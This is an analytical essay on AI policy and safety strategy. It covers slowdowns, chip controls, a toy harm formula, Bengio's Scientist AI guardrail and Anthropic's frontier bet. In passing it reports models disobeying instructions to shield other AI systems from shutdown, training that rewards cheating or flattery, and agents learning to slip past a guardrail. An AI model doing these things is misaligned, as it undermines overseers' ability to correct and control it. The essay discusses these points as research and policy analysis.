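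David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks that companies worried about the pace should slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers product liability to government approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says fears about AI are "becoming a panic". His advice is reasonable for a delay of a few weeks, which companies have shown they can manage, but it doesn't account for the competition that the employees described if the delay lasts years.

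The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits could help verify a slowdown, but the companies did not agree to slow down.

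In November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) quotes neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak's reply that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Whether it would depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. Inspectors would have to watch only a limited number of data centres if such a system needs 100,000 specialised chips, but Hodak would be right if it could run on a few home computers.

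A slowdown also requires companies to keep their models from being stolen. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and model weights. His reason, as Patel (2026) summarises it in *Paul Christiano*, is that if China stole a model during very rapid progress, American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models becoming dangerous. Better security would therefore make it easier for a company to stop, though it would not slow development directly.

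### China and the supply of chips

The United States and China have begun limited cooperation on AI safety. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps.

A hotline could help prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, and might build some trust. It doesn't require either country to slow down or let in inspectors. The plan weakens the claim that the two governments can never cooperate on AI, but is poor evidence that a treaty is close.

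Even Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, now agrees that society needs a sensible plan. In November, he debated the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the two agreed on the need for a plan, and on more overall than he had expected. Such a plan would avoid antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. On that estimate, even if automation is inevitable, there are still about 14 years in which policy could affect how it arrives.

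Controlling chips is the most promising way to enforce a limit. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Governments that controlled these supplies could deny them to developers who broke an agreement. Training large models is therefore easier to restrict than encryption software, which anyone could copy over the internet.

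Using that control can also make agreement harder. Amodei wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible, and the November essay combines safety cooperation with China and continued export controls. The controls slow Chinese developers and give the United States bargaining power, but they also encourage China to develop its own chip industry, after which the threat to withhold chips would have little effect. Chinese leaders may see a proposed limit on training as another attempt to keep their companies behind. A treaty that limited both countries' largest training runs would be easier to defend as fair than controls on Chinese buyers alone.

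Chip controls also do nothing about the chips companies already own, unless inspectors can check how companies use them. Like a compute cap, these controls become less useful as algorithms improve. Once a dangerous system needs far fewer chips, inspectors will have to watch many more buildings, including some owned by universities and medium-sized companies.

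## Choosing the less dangerous system when one will be built anyway

Nobody can be sure that restrictions on general AI will hold, so developers and funders also have to decide what to build if the restrictions fail. A company normally compares a new system with a world without it, but if somebody else would otherwise build something worse, the company should compare its system with that one.

Suppose a laboratory could build an alternative to a dangerous system. If it abstains, the expected harm is *p* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that somebody else builds the dangerous system and *H* is the harm that system would do. If the laboratory builds its alternative, the expected harm is

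*h* + *a* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *H*

Here *h* is the harm the alternative itself does, and *a* is the extra harm from speeding up the race. Displacement, *d*, is the share of the dangerous system's development or use that the alternative prevents.

Suppose *H* is 10 units of harm. A careful general system has an *h* of 6 and an *a* of 1. A narrow system has an *h* of 1 and an *a* of 0, and displaces 30 per cent of the dangerous system. If someone is certain to build the dangerous system, the narrow system's total harm is 1 + 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.

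| Choice | Expected harm if *p* = 1 | Expected harm if *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 10 | 6 |
| Build the narrow system (*d* = 0.3) | 8 | 5.2 |
| Build the careful general system (*d* = 1) | 7 | 7 |
| Build the careful general system (*d* = 0.5) | 12 | 10 |

These numbers are invented only to show what the ranking depends on. They leave out the benefits of each system, which could change the choice.

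Building the alternative is better than abstaining when it prevents more harm than it adds, which is when *h* + *a* is less than *d* × *p* × *H*. The narrow system meets this condition if *p* is above one third. The careful general system meets it if *p* is above 0.7 and it displaces the dangerous system completely. With half displacement it never does, because it adds 7 units of harm and prevents at most 5. Even with full displacement, it does worse than the narrow system when *p* is below about 0.86.

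"Somebody will build it anyway" is therefore only part of an argument for building the alternative. It supports a high *p*, but if *d* is zero, the alternative adds its own harm to the dangerous system's.

A laboratory that abstains can also have its staff work on treaties or inspections. If that work lowered *p* from 1 to 0.6, the expected harm would be 6, less than for any of the options at *p* = 1.

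### Popularity is not displacement

A safer product can sell well while displacing little of a dangerous one. Suppose 100 hospitals would buy a dangerous system. When a safer one goes on sale, 30 of them choose it instead, and 50 hospitals that would have bought neither also buy it. The safer system then has 80 customers and the dangerous one has 70, but the safer system has displaced only 30 per cent of the dangerous one's sales. The 50 new customers also add to the harm the safer system does.

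How much displacement helps also depends on the kind of harm. If the dangerous system gives bad medical advice, 30 per cent fewer users probably means about 30 per cent less harm. But if a single uncontrolled copy could cause a catastrophe, a 30 per cent loss of customers hardly helps unless the lost income stops the developer from building the system.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fund narrow models to prevent loss of control. A good protein model may take customers from general assistants without stopping anyone from training a more powerful one. If the narrow system in the example displaces nothing, it brings the total harm to 11, so only its benefits could justify building it.

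### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's main technical proposal is Scientist AI, a general and very capable AI that has no goals. Bengio and colleagues describe it in the 2025 paper that also discussed narrow agents. They propose using it for scientific research, as a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents, and to help develop more capable AI safely. In Aguirre's terms, it would have generality and intelligence but not autonomy.

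*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scientist AI would work. Its core, called the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, whereas an ordinary language model first learns to predict what a person would write next.

Before training, developers would rewrite the data to separate what people have said from established facts. Most text would be recorded as a claim made by a particular person. Only items such as computer-checked proofs, program outputs and direct measurements would count as facts. The Predictor would then learn to explain why people said what they did, and one possible explanation it must consider is that the claim is true.

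In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio used the example of people who say the Earth is flat. A model that imitates text might repeat the claim if it appeared often enough. The Predictor would also have to fit the rest of the data about the planet, so it should find a better explanation for the claim, such as that these people share a false belief. Users could then ask what shape the Earth is, not just what a person would say about it.

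The other main feature is that developers would never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio reasons that a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could gain from making the world easier to predict, or from lying to get more computing power. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of past data. It could still forecast the effects of an action, but training would not favour answers that bring about particular effects.

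Separate software would pass questions to the Predictor and decide what to do with the answers. Before releasing an answer, it would use the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withhold the answer if the increase exceeded a limit that people had chosen. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of the Predictor supervising agent software that proposes installing a software patch.

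### What the safety proof assumes

The 2026 paper proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Here, a Predictor is dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount.

The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

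Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it would have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

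The proof does not require independent errors, but this estimate does, and the errors probably wouldn't be independent. A network that fails to recognize the danger of flattery in one conversation is likely to fail the same way in thousands of others. A single failure of this kind could produce the whole pattern of errors, so *R* might be far larger than in the example.

The paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. The theorem follows from simple algebra if *C* has a limit. It specifies what developers would have to show about a real system, which nobody has yet shown.

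The argument also covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, interactions between Predictors, and agents that people build on top of a Predictor. The paper lists requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

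### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. So far LawZero has published mostly theory and research on other models. In one set of its experiments, for example, language models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, which bears on whether a model could detect that it is being trained.

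LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also wants to retrain a larger existing model, which would cost less and produce a more capable system but would lose the mathematical guarantee. Both experiments should show whether the method makes models more honest and whether it makes them less capable.

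The loss of ability from Scientist AI training has been hard to measure. LawZero found that most open models' test scores drop after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training might therefore be weak evidence of the method's own effect.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Users could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent with a program that repeatedly queries the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action and reports the result back. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that people might do this for military or economic purposes, and that doing so without the safeguards could lead to loss of control.

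LawZero now plans to build an agent because, as Bengio acknowledges, the world is demanding agents. If developers trained an agent separately from its guardrail, the agent might learn to find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Bengio proposes using one network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm, and preventing training from favouring actions whose harm the network can't estimate reliably. This is a sensible answer to accidental failures, but it doesn't stop a user who has a copy of the model from removing the guardrail.

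Any estimate of the harm from Scientist AI has to include the harm from agents that people make out of it. Suppose the Predictor does 1 unit of harm when people use it as intended and 10 if somebody turns it into an unguarded agent. Suppose also that a dangerous system is certain to exist and would do 10 units of harm, and that the Predictor would displace 30 per cent of it, preventing 3 units. Building the Predictor then does less harm than not building it only if the chance of its being turned into an unguarded agent is below about 22 per cent. LawZero or its partners could lower that chance by keeping the model's weights secret and refusing to answer long chains of questions about how to reach a goal.

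As a guardrail, Scientist AI would make dangerous systems less harmful without replacing them. This is the more likely use for now. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models, while a rival to ChatGPT is only a "maybe". If half of all dangerous agents had the guardrail and it prevented 60 per cent of the harm those agents would otherwise do, total harm would fall by 30 per cent, the same reduction as from a displacement of 0.3.

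A guardrail could also encourage companies to release more dangerous agents because they trust it to catch mistakes. It may be expensive too. Bengio agreed with the interviewer's estimate that a monitor as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the computing cost, although he thinks a guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm.

### Language models compared with reinforcement-learning agents

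When language models were weaker, some people on AI forums argued that researchers should work on them instead of on agents trained by reinforcement learning. A language model continues a piece of text and stops, and its operators can clear its memory after every question. An agent trained by reinforcement learning keeps looking for actions that earn more reward. Others replied that a very capable language model could still manipulate the people who read its answers.

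The leading models no longer fit this division. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, to improve their reasoning, teach them to use software tools and make their behaviour more acceptable to human raters. The old comparison between imitating text and learning from rewards is now a comparison between two stages in making the same product.

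Stopping training after the first stage, before reinforcement learning, would remove some of the danger, because rewards for results can favour cheating and rewards for approval can favour flattery. Bengio once showed a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil" in a talk to reinforcement-learning researchers.

But Bengio also thinks imitation is dangerous, because people with goals wrote the text that the models imitate. His main example is that some models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. It is hard to see how reinforcement learning would have rewarded this, but people often protect others like themselves. Bengio presents such explanations as hypotheses. Researchers could test them by putting the same model in the same situations before and after reinforcement learning, although models that have only learned to imitate text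 often don't follow instructions well enough for a fair comparison.

A model that only imitates text would probably do less harm than an agent, but it would displace few agents because it can't do the work customers buy them for. Its developer would also have to keep the weights private. Otherwise, other companies could use reinforcement learning to turn the model into an agent without paying for the most expensive part of the work.

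### A frontier system from a safety-minded developer

Anthropic builds some of the most capable general models while warning that such models could be catastrophic. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the company calls this a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to those who care less about safety.

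The company gave another reason in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who study only older, weaker models might therefore solve the wrong problems. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but they could have that access without working for a company that sells them. Some companies already give it to outside evaluators.

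A leading company can also influence its rivals. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that requires stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. Amodei's call for a slowdown probably got more attention because he runs a leading company. Such influence could reduce harm even if Anthropic took no customers from its rivals.

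In the earlier example, the careful general system adds 7 units of harm, so its displacement and influence together would have to prevent more than 70 per cent of the dangerous system's harm for total harm to fall. Published frameworks are weak evidence of an effect that large. OpenAI had published one and still reportedly dismantled the team that rated its models against it.

Anthropic's constitution says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, interprets Anthropic as believing that what it expects to do probably should be illegal, but that others would do it more dangerously.

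### Does entering the race speed it up?

Critics object that a careful company adds to the race it worries about. It attracts investors and engineers, and gives its rivals a stronger model to beat and to distil from.

Anthropic recognised this danger in 2023. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023. The episode supports both sides. Anthropic's restraint didn't keep chatbots off the market, which suggests a high *p*. But ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and competing products, which shows how much one release can speed up a race.

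The company has since become a leader in the race, and METR's estimate of its recent acceleration weakens the argument that it is only keeping up with less careful rivals.

Some people argue that capabilities research can reduce the danger, which would make *a* negative. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position*, an online essay, argues that safety researchers can't do much until they know what advanced AI looks like. If developers make progress now, while computing power is scarcer, the later stages may come more gradually and leave researchers more time to study them. One commenter asks whether ten years to prepare, with the right kind of AI available only in the last two, would be better than six years with it available throughout.

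Another commenter answers that this argument holds only if early research makes later progress more gradual. If it only brings everything forward, safety researchers lose years of work and gain nothing. Researchers can also know that a model performs well without understanding how it works. Engineers learn much more about an engine by putting sensors inside it than by hearing that it runs faster than expected. The argument therefore supports research on how models work more strongly than research that only makes them more capable.

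### When everyone expects someone else to build it

The formula treats *p* as a fact about other people, but each developer's decision also affects what the others expect. If enough companies agree with Barnett and colleagues that others will go ahead anyway, *p* can rise a great deal.

Suppose five companies could build the dangerous system, and each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so if it decides for itself. For any one company, the chance that at least one of the other four builds it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. If all five come to believe that the system is inevitable, and each one's chance of building it rises to 80 per cent, the figure becomes 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 per cent.

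These results are close to the two values of *p* in the first table. At 0.6, the careful general system is worse than abstaining even with full displacement, but at 1 it is better. Each of the five companies could therefore estimate *p* correctly and conclude that it should build, even though all of them would have been safer if none had believed the system was inevitable. A company can partly avoid this outcome by promising to stop if its rivals do and by supporting inspections that would make the promise credible.

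### Less dangerous can still be unacceptable

The least dangerous system available can still be too dangerous to build. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he finds even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying unacceptable. On that view, a company that cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 7 has done something useful but has no right to impose the remaining 7 per cent on everyone else.

Wiblin said that people who try to fix current systems tend to reason that if simple fixes cut the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to 10, that 40-point reduction is four times as large as any that could follow. Bengio replied that people should both fix current systems and develop a safer design, since developing the design would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. His reply answers what to fund, but not whether companies should go ahead while the risk is still 10 per cent.

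The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in 1973. In his example, George, a chemist who needs work, can get a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only total harm matters, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out the special responsibility people have for their own actions, as opposed to those of others.

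Anthropic's defenders can answer that the people a weapon would kill care more about whether it exists than about George's conscience. That reply is strong if George would slow the research down, but much weaker if he does the job very well.

### Estimating *p*, *a* and *d*

To estimate *p*, a developer has to specify the system and a deadline. For agents like those already on sale, *p* is 1, but that doesn't make it 1 for superintelligence by 2030. The best evidence would be how many companies could build the system, what they do when one of them stops, and whether governments can detect and punish violations. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were too short to show whether rivals would have followed.

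For *a*, researchers could check whether rivals bring forward their releases or spend more after a careful company launches a strong model. But a new generation of chips could make all the companies speed up at once, so timing alone wouldn't prove that the launch caused rivals to hurry. Internal plans and emails would be better evidence. It would also help to know whether the careful company's investors would otherwise have funded its competitors or something else.

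Displacement of use is probably the easiest of the three to measure. Competition authorities already estimate what share of the customers who leave one product go to a particular rival. Suppose a safer model has 10,000 customers, and when its price rises, 60 per cent of those who leave switch to a dangerous rival. If the same share of all its customers would use the rival without the safer model, the safer model keeps about 6,000 customers away from it. If the rival now has 14,000 customers, it would otherwise have 20,000, so displacement is 30 per cent. Estimating how much development a product prevents is harder, because it depends on whether the rival's investors would give up.

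Companies hold most of this evidence, and those that want to build have an incentive to estimate a high *p*, a high *d* and a low *a*. Bengio thinks people in any organisation, including his own, become too optimistic about their work because they want to feel good about it. Outside evaluators could check the estimates if companies gave them customer data, investment plans and access to the models.
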